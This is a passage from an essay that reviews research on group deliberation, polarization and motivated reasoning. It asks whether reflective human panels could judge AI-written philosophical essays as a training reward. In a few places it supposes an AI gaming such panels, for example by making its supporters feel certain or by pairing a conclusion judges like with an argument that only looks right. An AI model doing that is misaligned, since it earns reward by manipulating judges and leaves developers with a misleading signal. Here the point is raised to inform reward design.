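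The disagreement matters because the members of a group influence each other, so twelve people who deliberate together provide less information than twelve who judge alone. Suppose that, averaged over all possible groups, people would rate the second pig essay one point higher than the first. Suppose also that individuals differ in how much they prefer it, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that a share ρ of this variation comes from which group they joined. The average preference in a group of m people then has a standard error of

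3 × √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

If the group makes no difference, ρ is 0, and a group of twelve would prefer the first essay about 12% of the time. If ρ is 0.2, that rises to 26%. Forty such groups together would almost never get the ranking wrong, but at 168 hours per group, they would need 6,720 hours to judge one pair of essays. Dallas had about forty groups, so its averages are probably much more reliable than any one group's verdict.

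Developers wouldn't need this much certainty about every pair, because a reward model learns from many verdicts. But adding groups doesn't remove an error they all share, and every group in Dallas had the same briefing and heard the same experts. Opinions on immigration moved strongly in one direction. Fishkin and colleagues describe their efforts to balance the material, but another equally fair-minded committee might have chosen other facts and experts. To measure how much that choice affects opinions, organisers would have to give comparable samples different briefings on the same question, each of which both sides accepted as fair.

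### From policies to philosophical arguments

Policy questions mix facts with values, so people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. A Democrat who wants poor workers to earn more might stop supporting a $15 minimum wage after hearing what it would do to small towns. We can learn little from such changes about how a group would weigh the pigs' suffering once it knew the facts.

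Neblo's students provide better evidence, because affirmative action and military service are largely questions of value. The most effective argument against excluding gay people from the military was a comparison with President Truman's decision to desegregate it. Black students had been more opposed than white students to letting gay people serve, but many changed their minds when they heard this comparison. They already believed the army had been wrong to segregate soldiers by race, and the comparison made them ask whether their opposition to gay people serving was consistent with that belief. This way of revising beliefs is very close to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and the new opinions lasted at least five weeks.

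Participants in these experiments mostly judged proposals, but the reward depends on their judgments of reasoning. Someone may come to support a trade agreement without being able to tell a good argument for it from a bad one. The Citizens' Initiative Reviews come closest to having participants judge reasoning, since panels have to pick out the most important arguments on each side. But Knobloch and Gastil asked participants how well they had done this and did not check the arguments.

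Another difference is that most Americans come to a discussion of immigration or affirmative action with experiences and half-formed arguments of their own, but few have ever thought about Newcomb's problem. Citizens judging essays on decision theory would be in much the same position as the students discussing the flat tax, who knew too little to challenge whoever sounded sure of themselves. A good briefing might prevent this, but for many philosophical questions it would have to teach a good deal of philosophy first, and whoever wrote it would have even more influence over the verdict than the committee in Dallas had.

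## Laboratory experiments on group discussion

Nobody could check whether the citizens in Dallas were right more often after their weekend than before. In the laboratory, psychologists can give groups puzzles and factual questions with known answers and count how many they get right. Discussion helps a great deal with some kinds of question and much less with others.

### Puzzles that groups solve and individuals don't

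In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the E, often together with the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

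Only 10% to 20% of people solve this problem alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites a 1998 experiment in which 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Other experiments have found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) lists two, in which success rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups and from 20% to 63%.

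Some of this gain comes from having more people. If 10% of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one solver. If 20% can, the chance is 67%, and groups that always adopted the solver's answer would then do about as well as the groups that reached 63%. Reaching 80% from a base of 10% requires something more, such as groups working out an answer that no member had at the start. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) reviews several experiments in which groups did this by combining the correct parts of members' partly wrong answers.

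Someone who has the right answer usually needs to explain it to convince others. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested another possible explanation for groups' success, that the person who is right tends to sound most confident. They used written arguments so that a speaker's manner couldn't influence anyone. They gave 42 students in Paris three trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think it costs ten. Each student then read a short argument by an earlier participant. Students who were wrong switched to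 the right answer 45% of the time after reading an argument for it, while no student who was right switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. In later experiments with real groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

The researchers had chosen problems for which a good argument should be decisive. They also describe an earlier experiment, by Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. So a more confident partner can prevail over a correct one even in mathematics, where the correct partner could in principle have proved the answer.

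Groups gain less on other tasks. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found that groups were only somewhat better than individuals at judging logical arguments. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, 38% of individuals, 65% of pairs and 75% of larger groups solved a problem about stabilizing the climate, though only the difference between individuals and larger groups was statistically significant. When members of the pairs then said privately which answer they would have chosen themselves, they were right no more often than before they had talked. Depending on the task, organisers of a deliberation may therefore get a better verdict by asking for a joint answer or by asking each member separately.

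### Averaging the answers of several groups

In the Wason task, one member can prove the answer to the others. Discussion can also help with questions whose answers nobody in a typical group can prove, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium this question and seven others. Everyone wrote down a guess within 20 seconds. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

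The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. People's own second answers also had 31% less error than their first. Having a second try doesn't fully explain this improvement, because on the questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the second answers reduced error by less than 3%.

A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first guesses, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of at least three groups. Discussion had made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. Some groups' answers were too high and others too low, so averaging them cancelled out much of the error. For the same reason, averaging the answers of people from different groups was more accurate than averaging those of the same number of people who had talked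 to each other. On a fixed budget, this favours several small panels over one large one, at least for questions like these.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in online chatrooms with 125 groups of four. They again found that averaging group answers worked better than averaging first guesses. They also had transcripts, which showed that some groups pooled their guesses while others broke the problem into parts. For example, a group estimating the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk might compare it to a 20-storey building and guess the number of steps per floor.

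Groups that relied more on breaking problems down made smaller errors, although their members had been no more accurate beforehand. The correlation was weak, at −0.20, but researchers confirmed the effect in a second study by telling some groups to use this method and others to combine their initial guesses. Groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate. Christiano's imaginary adviser J likewise helped only people who could turn hard questions into easier ones. Giving people a weekend to deliberate may help little if they only repeat their first impressions.

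Judges can also combine their opinions by voting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), several people judged debates between AI systems. A weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, raising it from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Why people judge others' arguments better than their own

Mercier and Sperber explain the success of groups with their argumentative theory of reasoning. They think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade each other and to avoid being misled. A speaker who wants to persuade looks for arguments on one side, and can start with a weak one because the listener will object if it isn't good enough. A listener who accepts bad arguments may be deceived, so listeners have reason to check them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased and careless when they produce arguments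 but demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Two people who disagree can then reason better together than either would alone.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 237 people, who solved five logic problems and explained their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with what the researchers described as another person's answer and argument. For one problem, the argument was really the participant's own, and the researchers had misreported the participant's earlier answer.

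Among people who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%), so they were not simply dismissing whatever they thought a stranger had written, but they still rejected many good arguments. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. This comparison leaves out the 53% of participants who said they had noticed the switch. People who had originally been right were more likely to notice, so the people who remained were not typical.

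The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, but the proposal to train AI on considered judgments doesn't depend on it. People check an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, so panelists who all like an essay's conclusion may judge the essay as leniently as if they had written it themselves.

People also need a reason to put effort into evaluating arguments. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which students read arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam. Among students who would have to take the exam, strong arguments were much more persuasive than weak ones. This is better evidence than the field studies could provide that people respond to the quality of arguments, but few judges of an essay on decision theory will have such a personal interest in judging it correctly.

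Reflecting alone is a poor substitute for talking with an opponent. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some people spent seven minutes writing about their view of a policy, including what they didn't know and how an opponent might reason, while others watched an unrelated video. The writers ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than the video watchers, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

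### The Colorado experiment

If nobody in a group disagrees, its members may only give each other more reasons to believe what they already think. Sunstein (1999) argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion regularly moves groups further in the direction they already leaned.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005 and described the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and formed ten groups of about six, each from a single city. The groups discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

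As *The Empty Chair* (2025) summarises the results, liberals moved further left and conservatives further right. Opinions within each group also became more alike, including in the private answers, and the two cities ended up further apart. In Dallas, where each group included people from both parties, the parties had moved closer together.

The Colorado questions had no answer key, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. But if each question has a right answer somewhere on the scale from strong opposition to strong support, then when discussion moved the two cities' average opinions apart, it must have moved at least one of them further from that answer.

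### One-sided arguments and social comparison

One explanation is that like-minded people mostly know arguments for the same side. Suppose there are seven arguments for civil unions and seven against, all equally strong. Each member of a six-person liberal group knows three arguments for and one against, so each leans in favour by two arguments. Together, they might know all seven arguments for and only two against. After they share these, everyone leans in favour by five. They also agree more closely because they have all heard the same arguments. Their mistake is to treat a one-sided set of arguments as representative, even though they judge each argument correctly.

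The other explanation is social comparison. People want to compare well with others in their group. Someone who thought she was unusually committed to civil unions may discover that everyone else is just as committed, and adopt a stronger position to stay ahead. Someone with doubts may play them down. This can happen even if nobody hears a new argument. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, but the exchange of arguments had larger effects.

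These explanations suggest different remedies. A balanced briefing could supply the missing arguments, but it wouldn't stop people from competing to seem committed. Private ratings reduce the pressure to say what the group approves of, but they don't correct for people sincerely changing their minds after hearing only one side. In the Colorado experiment, opinions had become more extreme even when people gave them in private.

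### Whether better procedures prevent polarization

Mercier and Sperber think Sunstein's law applies mainly to artificial situations, because people who agree don't usually start a debate. They note that when members of a group disagree, discussion often makes opinions less extreme. But deliberation panels are one of those artificial situations, because their members have to discuss an essay even if they all liked it from the start.

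Li and colleagues recently studied the quality of discussion in mixed groups, but not polarization. They had 391 groups of three read a short neutral briefing and then discuss public policies in an anonymous text chat. A language model scored the messages on qualities such as how well they justified a position and how much they respected counterarguments. The 303 groups with members on both sides scored higher than the 88 one-sided groups. Disagreement may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't assign people to one-sided groups at random. They formed these groups when they couldn't find enough people on the other side, mostly on whether to end federal funding for public broadcasting.

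A Finnish experiment by Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested the effect of structure more directly. They randomly assigned like-minded people to discuss the status of the Swedish language either freely or with a facilitator and rules for deliberation. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the structured ones. This suggests that good procedures can keep a group from becoming more extreme even when everyone starts on the same side, though it is one experiment on one issue.

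*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues) looked for polarization in the small groups of deliberative polls and found that it was neither routine nor strong. These polls combine mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefings, so the result supports the combination but doesn't show which part matters most.

Random selection produces mixed groups only if the population is divided. If 20% of people reject the assumption that eating pigs is acceptable, a random panel of twelve will include at least one of them 93% of the time. If only 5% reject it, more than half of such panels will include no one who does, so everyone on a panel judging the pig essay would often share its hidden premise. Organisers could recruit dissenters deliberately, but they would first have to know which assumption would matter.

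### Which right answers a group can recognise

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed conditions under which a member with the right answer should be able to convince a group. Members must share a way of settling the question and have enough information to use it. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when somebody explains it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The Wason task meets all these conditions. Once someone points out that there might be a vowel behind the 7, everyone can see why that card matters.

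Parts of philosophy meet them too. When someone notices that the first pig essay never argues that eating pigs is acceptable, the others can reread the essay and check. They can also check whether an essay contradicts itself or whether its conclusion follows from its premises. But no member can demonstrate in this way how much a pig's suffering should count against a child's life.

It is hard to test whether arguments improve people's answers to Newcomb's problem, because philosophers disagree about which answer is correct. Trouche, Sander and Mercier mention a study in which Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments for both answers to several problems, including Newcomb's. On most of the problems, more people moved towards the answer that the researchers considered correct than away from it. But on Newcomb's problem, a shift in either direction would show only which argument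 people found more persuasive.

When nobody can demonstrate the answer, confidence tends to matter more. Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite evidence that, on questions of perception and general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's answer by weighting each member's opinion by that member's confidence. An AI could therefore win verdicts by learning to make its supporters on the panel feel certain, without improving its arguments. Developers could reduce this risk by basing an essay's reward less on the panel's overall preference and more on whether a search finds specific errors that every member can check, but then they would largely not be scoring how the essay weighs values.

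## Experiments on motivated reasoning in reflective people

People in the card experiments could give up a wrong answer without losing anything they cared about. Someone judging an essay on pigs may have a stake in the conclusion, because they eat pork every day or gave it up with difficulty. Motivated reasoning means assessing information to serve a goal other than accuracy, such as keeping a belief one values.

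A judge can make two kinds of error. Random errors mostly cancel out when organisers average many judges. Bias towards a conclusion the judge already favours cancels out only if other judges lean the opposite way. The case for considered judgment depends on reflection reducing both. But reflection might reduce random errors while helping people find better defences of what they already believe. After a weekend of deliberation, the judges would then be more consistent and more confident, and their verdicts would be easier for a reward model to predict, but might be no closer to the right answer.

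### A test of reflection

The cognitive reflection test measures whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. One of its three questions is the bat-and-ball problem. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to work out how many days it took to cover half the lake. Many people think of 24, but the answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

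Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave the test to 1,750 American adults. Only 25% solved the lily-pad problem, and the average score was 0.65 out of 3. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well. Kahan then asked participants how far they agreed, on a six-point scale, that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. He told everyone that psychologists believe it is, and gave two of the three groups an additional piece of information about earlier results. These were the average ratings:

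| Additional information | Left-leaning participants | Right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept evidence of climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject evidence of climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Both sides had a higher opinion of the test when told that their own side scored higher on it, and by similar amounts. If this came from a failure to check first reactions, people who scored well on the test should have done it less, but they didn't. When participants heard that people who reject the evidence score higher, the gap between the two sides was 28 percentage points wider among people with two right answers than among people with none. When they heard the opposite, it was only 8 points wider, which could easily be chance. Only the first of these results supports the idea that reflective people are more biased.

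### The skin cream and the gun ban

A test's validity is a matter of opinion, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a question with a right answer. They first measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. The average participant answered 3.7 of the nine questions correctly. Each participant then saw the results of an invented experiment. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, later reused the same numbers. In one version, they describe patients with a rash:

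| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The cream seems to work, since 223 of its users got better and only 75 got worse. It also seems to work if one compares the 223 users who got better with the 107 others who did. But the groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions:

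223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%, and 107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

People who used the cream did worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the column headings, so the right answer was that the cream helped. Two other versions used the same numbers for how many cities had a rise or fall in crime, comparing cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't.

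Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. Three quarters of the most numerate tenth got that problem right, compared with only 57% for the gun ban problem. Participants were more likely to read the table correctly when it supported their own side, and this advantage was larger for more numerate people. According to the researchers' statistical model, it was 25 percentage points for people with three right answers on the numeracy test and 45 points for people with seven. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4.

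Numeracy seems to have helped people mainly when the right answer was one they would like. If the table showed that the ban increased crime, a highly numerate conservative was 21 points more likely to read it correctly than a less numerate one. If it showed that the ban reduced crime, the difference was only 3 points. For liberals, the difference was 32 points when the table showed a reduction in crime and 11 when it showed an increase. Neither the 3-point nor the 11-point difference is distinguishable from zero.

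Kahan and colleagues think that people try a shortcut first and stop if they like the result. If they don't like it, those with the ability look harder and discover that they should compare proportions. People can't have been giving their party's answer without looking at the table. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones whenever the correct answer favored their party.

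The researchers consider this behaviour rational for the individual. One citizen's opinion about guns has practically no effect on crime, but that citizen can lose friends by holding the wrong one. They think few factual questions carry such a risk. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. On such questions, the researchers expect that people with more reasoning ability will use it to get closer to the truth.

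### What survived replication

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people interpreted data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected to their calling this a failure to replicate. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he pointed out that their sample differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His objection is reasonable, because a small study of similar people can easily miss a difference between people.

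Later studies were much larger. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) had 3,000 participants. Yu and Opfer report that it found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology, but other researchers describe the results as mixed.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) answered Kahan's objection most directly. The study used a random sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that such a sample would be representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the numbers from the original experiment. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More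 numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics.

On gun control, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's, though this could be chance. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with only 2 points for those above it. Only the results on taxation resembled Kahan's, and that could also be chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier study, in Australia, that replicated the original finding, six that did not, and three with mixed results. There is therefore good evidence that people read data in a slanted way, but not that more numerate people do so more.

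Some evidence still points the other way. PsyPost's *study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger* describes surveys of 1,267 Americans between February and July 2020, in which people with higher cognitive ability were more politically divided about COVID-19. They may be better at defending their beliefs, or they may follow politics more closely and know better what their own side thinks. The surveys can't separate these explanations. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the same subject, which Stagnaro and colleagues count among the failures to replicate.

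### Giving people more time

All these studies compare people who differ in ability, so they don't show what happens when the same people think for longer, as they would in a deliberation. Careful people might be less slanted than others and still become more slanted over a weekend, or they might start out more slanted and become less so.

In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) gave about 1,200 Swedes tables on whether communities that took in refugees had more crime and whether companies with gender quotas did worse. Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each table, and the others had as long as they liked. People's readings of both tables were slanted toward their own views. Those who thought of themselves as Swedes more than as world citizens were 14 points less likely to see that crime had fallen, and those who put equality before free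 choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to see that companies with quotas had done worse.

The time limit made no difference to this slant. More numerate people showed less of it on refugees and more of it on quotas, and it is unclear why. The experiment counts equally against the idea that thinking for longer automatically makes people more biased and the hope that it makes them less biased. But the typical participant took only 56 seconds without a time limit, compared with 32 seconds with one. That difference is much smaller than the one between five minutes and a weekend, and no participant heard an opposing argument.

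At least one result supports the worry. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, cites an experiment by Bago and colleagues as suggesting that more elaborate reasoning leads people to process information in line with their beliefs. The speakers planned to repeat the experiment with less risk of a biased sample. Even if the result holds, people might do this for a reason other than protecting a belief.

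### The same pattern without a motive

People on opposite political sides also start with different beliefs about the facts. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this often prevents the usual experiments from showing that reasoning is politically motivated. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence people see but not their prior beliefs, and it is reasonable for people to be more suspicious of evidence that conflicts with everything else they know.

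Kahan's experiment with the reflection test shows how this could work. Suppose a liberal is 80% confident that people who accept the evidence on climate change are more open-minded than people who reject it, while a conservative is 20% confident. Both initially think there is a 60% chance that the test is valid. For simplicity, assume that a valid test always gives the more open-minded group the higher score and that an invalid test is equally likely to favour either group. Both then hear that people who reject the evidence score higher.

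If the test is valid, the liberal thinks there was a 20% chance of this result. If it is invalid, the chance was 50%. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, the liberal's probability that the test is valid becomes

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 38%

For the conservative, it becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48 / 0.68 ≈ 71%

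The liberal and the conservative were both 60% confident that the test was valid, and they are now 33 points apart, though neither cares which group is more open-minded. If the result had gone the other way, their confidence levels would have been reversed. Both also learned from the evidence. The liberal's confidence that people who accept climate change are more open-minded falls from 80% to 50%, and the conservative's falls from 20% to 6%. Someone who didn't notice that the result was evidence about the test's validity would stay at 60%. Reflective people are more likely to notice this, so they could end up further apart than unreflective people even if nobody had a motive to favor either group.

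The skin cream and gun tables are a harder case, because participants had to say what the data showed and not whether they believed it. Prior beliefs can still matter if people are unsure of their arithmetic. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the table will show that the ban reduced crime. She works it out quickly and gets the opposite answer, but she knows that her quick calculations are right only 70% of the time. The probability that she has read it correctly is

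(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

She would do better to bet against her own calculation. But if her calculations were right 95% of the time, this one would have an 83% chance of being right, and she should trust it. This simple model therefore predicts that slant shrinks as numeracy rises, unless numerate people also have much firmer expectations. The model better explains the partisan gap, which has replicated, than the widening of that gap with numeracy, which mostly hasn't.

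Expectations also seem to matter in Kahan and colleagues' own data. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work. People can also sensibly recheck a surprising result and accept an expected one, and this looks very much like stopping at a shortcut when they like its answer. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, examines how the numeracy effect is supposed to arise on Kahan's account.

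Researchers can try to separate the effects of prior belief and political identity by asking people what they believe before showing them the data. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, agreement with a person's prior belief raised accuracy by about 6 points, and agreement with their political side still raised it by 8. This is evidence that identity has some effect, but a brief question may not capture everything a person thinks they know, and whatever it misses could show up as an effect of politics.

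Yu and Opfer reached a different conclusion with 1,000 people recruited online. Political identity didn't produce Kahan's pattern, but attitudes towards each question did, even for the skin cream, which nobody is likely to feel loyal to. They take this to mean that people were protecting prior beliefs more than political identities. The result calls for caution, partly because they hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Also, people were right about the skin cream 37% of the time when the data agreed with their expectations and 61% of the time when the data didn't, which is the opposite of what either explanation predicts.

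### Where reflection helps

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people who think more analytically are better at telling true news from false, whether or not the news suits their politics. They conclude, in a passage quoted by Nautilus, that political identity is not the main reason people fail at this. Analytic thinkers also seem to learn better from evidence. According to Strömbäck and colleagues, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found in *Bayesian or biased?* that people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test updated their political beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule.

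These findings are encouraging, but news is an easy case in one respect, because people can often catch a false story by stopping to compare it with what they already know. Reflection applies a person's other beliefs to the question, so it improves their judgment only if those beliefs are mostly right. In ethics, two careful people can each judge an essay by a consistent set of beliefs and end up further apart, as the liberal and the conservative did over the test. An observer who didn't know which beliefs were right couldn't tell which person reflection had helped.

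The question of motive is still open. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews unresolved problems in the field, including the role of prior beliefs and whether motivated reasoning is irrational. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate participants treated two invented studies more equally, but the data couldn't show whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that matched their attitude.

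For training an AI, the size of a judge's slant matters more than its cause, because the AI earns the same extra reward for agreeing with a judge who is protecting a belief as with one who sincerely finds the opposite implausible. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since better information might correct a mistaken expectation but would do little for someone who fears what their friends will think.

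### Choosing and weighting judges

Organisers have good reason to prefer careful judges, who make fewer mistakes. But in the best replication, careful readers were as slanted as careless ones, so organisers need to deal with slant separately. Giving careful judges more weight can even add to it. Suppose judges rate an essay one point higher if they like its conclusion and one point lower if they dislike it. In an evenly split panel of twelve, these effects cancel out. If the organisers double the weight of the four judges who score best on a reflection test, and all four like the conclusion, that side has 10 of the 16 votes and the average rating rises by a quarter of a point. The organisers could avoid this by giving both sides equal total weight.

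They also have to balance the panel by members' prior views on the question it is judging. In Yu and Opfer's sample, political outlook correlated only weakly (0.24) with beliefs about whether gun control increases crime, so a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may be quite unbalanced on that question. For the pig essays, it would be better to ask people beforehand what they think about eating pigs and experimenting on them. For Newcomb's problem, most people have no group to be loyal to, though a philosopher who has spent years defending one answer may have a reputation to protect.

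Organisers could measure slant directly with a method like swapping the column headings. They could write two arguments with the same structure and opposite conclusions, show each judge one of them, and compare the ratings of judges who like the conclusion with those of judges who don't. With enough such pairs, they could also estimate each judge's slant. Someone who finds a conclusion very implausible has some reason to suspect a false premise. Asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises avoids this problem, since the answer doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true.

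Clearer presentation may help as much as better judges. When Yu and Opfer drew the data as shaded lines of equal length, so that people could compare the proportions visually, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The drawings helped about equally on the problems about guns and skin cream, so they seem to have reduced ordinary errors rather than bias. An essay's premises could similarly go in a list beside the text.

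If Kahan and colleagues are right about where people stop checking, an AI could earn high scores by giving a panel a conclusion its members like and an argument that looks right at first glance. Another day of deliberation wouldn't help much if everyone had stopped checking on the first morning. Judges who dislike the conclusion would be the best protection, at least against errors they can demonstrate to the others. When a table of gun-control data is misleading, able people who dislike the shortcut's answer are the most likely to work out the proportions.

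## Studies of philosophical and moral judgments after reflection

People who misread the gun table could have checked their answer with a calculator, but no calculation settles whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, or whether someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock knows what time it is. Researchers have asked people questions like these after giving some of them more time, better arguments or an hour of discussion. Reflection could change people's verdicts without increasing agreement, and it could change verdicts or increase agreement without making people more sensitive to the quality of an argument. That sensitivity matters most for a reward, because without it an AI gains nothing by arguing well.

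### Reflective people and people who reflect

Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (2021) reviews research on how reflection relates to philosophical judgments. Byrd uses "reflection" to mean consciously reconsidering a first response. People who do well on the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, are more likely to be atheists or agnostics and to share most philosophers' view of certain puzzles about knowledge. Several studies also linked high scores to consequentialist judgments, which accept a harm to prevent a greater one. But later studies linked reflection to judgments based on moral rules as well, and some of the original links failed to replicate. The link with religion appears only in some countries.

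Like the studies of numeracy, these comparisons between people don't show whether reflecting changes anyone's mind, or which view is better. Byrd points out that resisting the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem doesn't show that someone's philosophical beliefs have benefited from reflection.

To find out what reflection does, researchers have to get randomly chosen people to reflect more. According to Byrd, such attempts have had "underwhelming effects" on philosophical judgments, and some have moved people in the opposite direction to the one the correlations suggested.

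### An extra minute

The most thorough attempt is *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021), which reports five experiments with 1,803 people recruited online. Participants judged four thought experiments on which philosophers largely agree but many other people disagree with them. In one, Wanda looks at a station clock that has been broken for days but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers think she doesn't know the time. In another, a student named Kate has learned the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, goes blank in the exam, and hesitantly writes down the correct year. More than 80% of people said that Kate knew the answer, but only about 30% said that she believed it. Most philosophers think nobody can know something without believing it.

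The researchers tried four ways of making people reflect. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, some expected double pay for the right answer, some expected to have to explain their answer, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. The researchers compared these groups with people who simply answered.

Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference. In the second experiment, people who expected a bonus were more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, which moved their answers further from the philosophers' view. In the first experiment, the bonus had seemed to have the opposite effect. With 18 comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is roughly 7%. People who chose to take longer, or who said they enjoyed analytic thinking, didn't answer differently overall either.

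The experiments could have missed modest effects. The first had only about 36 people in each group, so a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only differences of more than 30 percentage points. The fourth, with 701 participants, had a 75% chance of detecting a small effect and found none.

Kneer and colleagues chose to study what they call "thin" reflection, which requires only attention and effort. They were answering philosophers who dismiss surveys of ordinary people as collections of gut reactions. Some of those philosophers have a more demanding kind of reflection in mind. Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks a researcher has to talk with people, vary the examples and draw out the implications of their answers. The experiments didn't test this kind of reflection, and a weekend of deliberation resembles it much more than it resembles a minute's wait. Byrd also suspects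 that short interventions are too weak, and recommends weeks of training in reasoning and conversations with people who hold very different views. Still, the results suggest that developers can't get considered judgments just by making their usual raters wait or offering them a bonus.

### Strong and weak arguments

Kneer and colleagues gave people time to think but no new material to consider. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) varied both the time and the material. Its participants judged a case of incest between consenting adult siblings, which people tend to condemn strongly and keep condemning whatever arguments they hear. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had written a well-known story about two such siblings, Julie and Mark. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* explains that they designed the story to be harmless so that people couldn't justify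 their disapproval by pointing to harm.

Participants read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence, and the researchers encouraged some of them to deliberate for longer. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the extra time.

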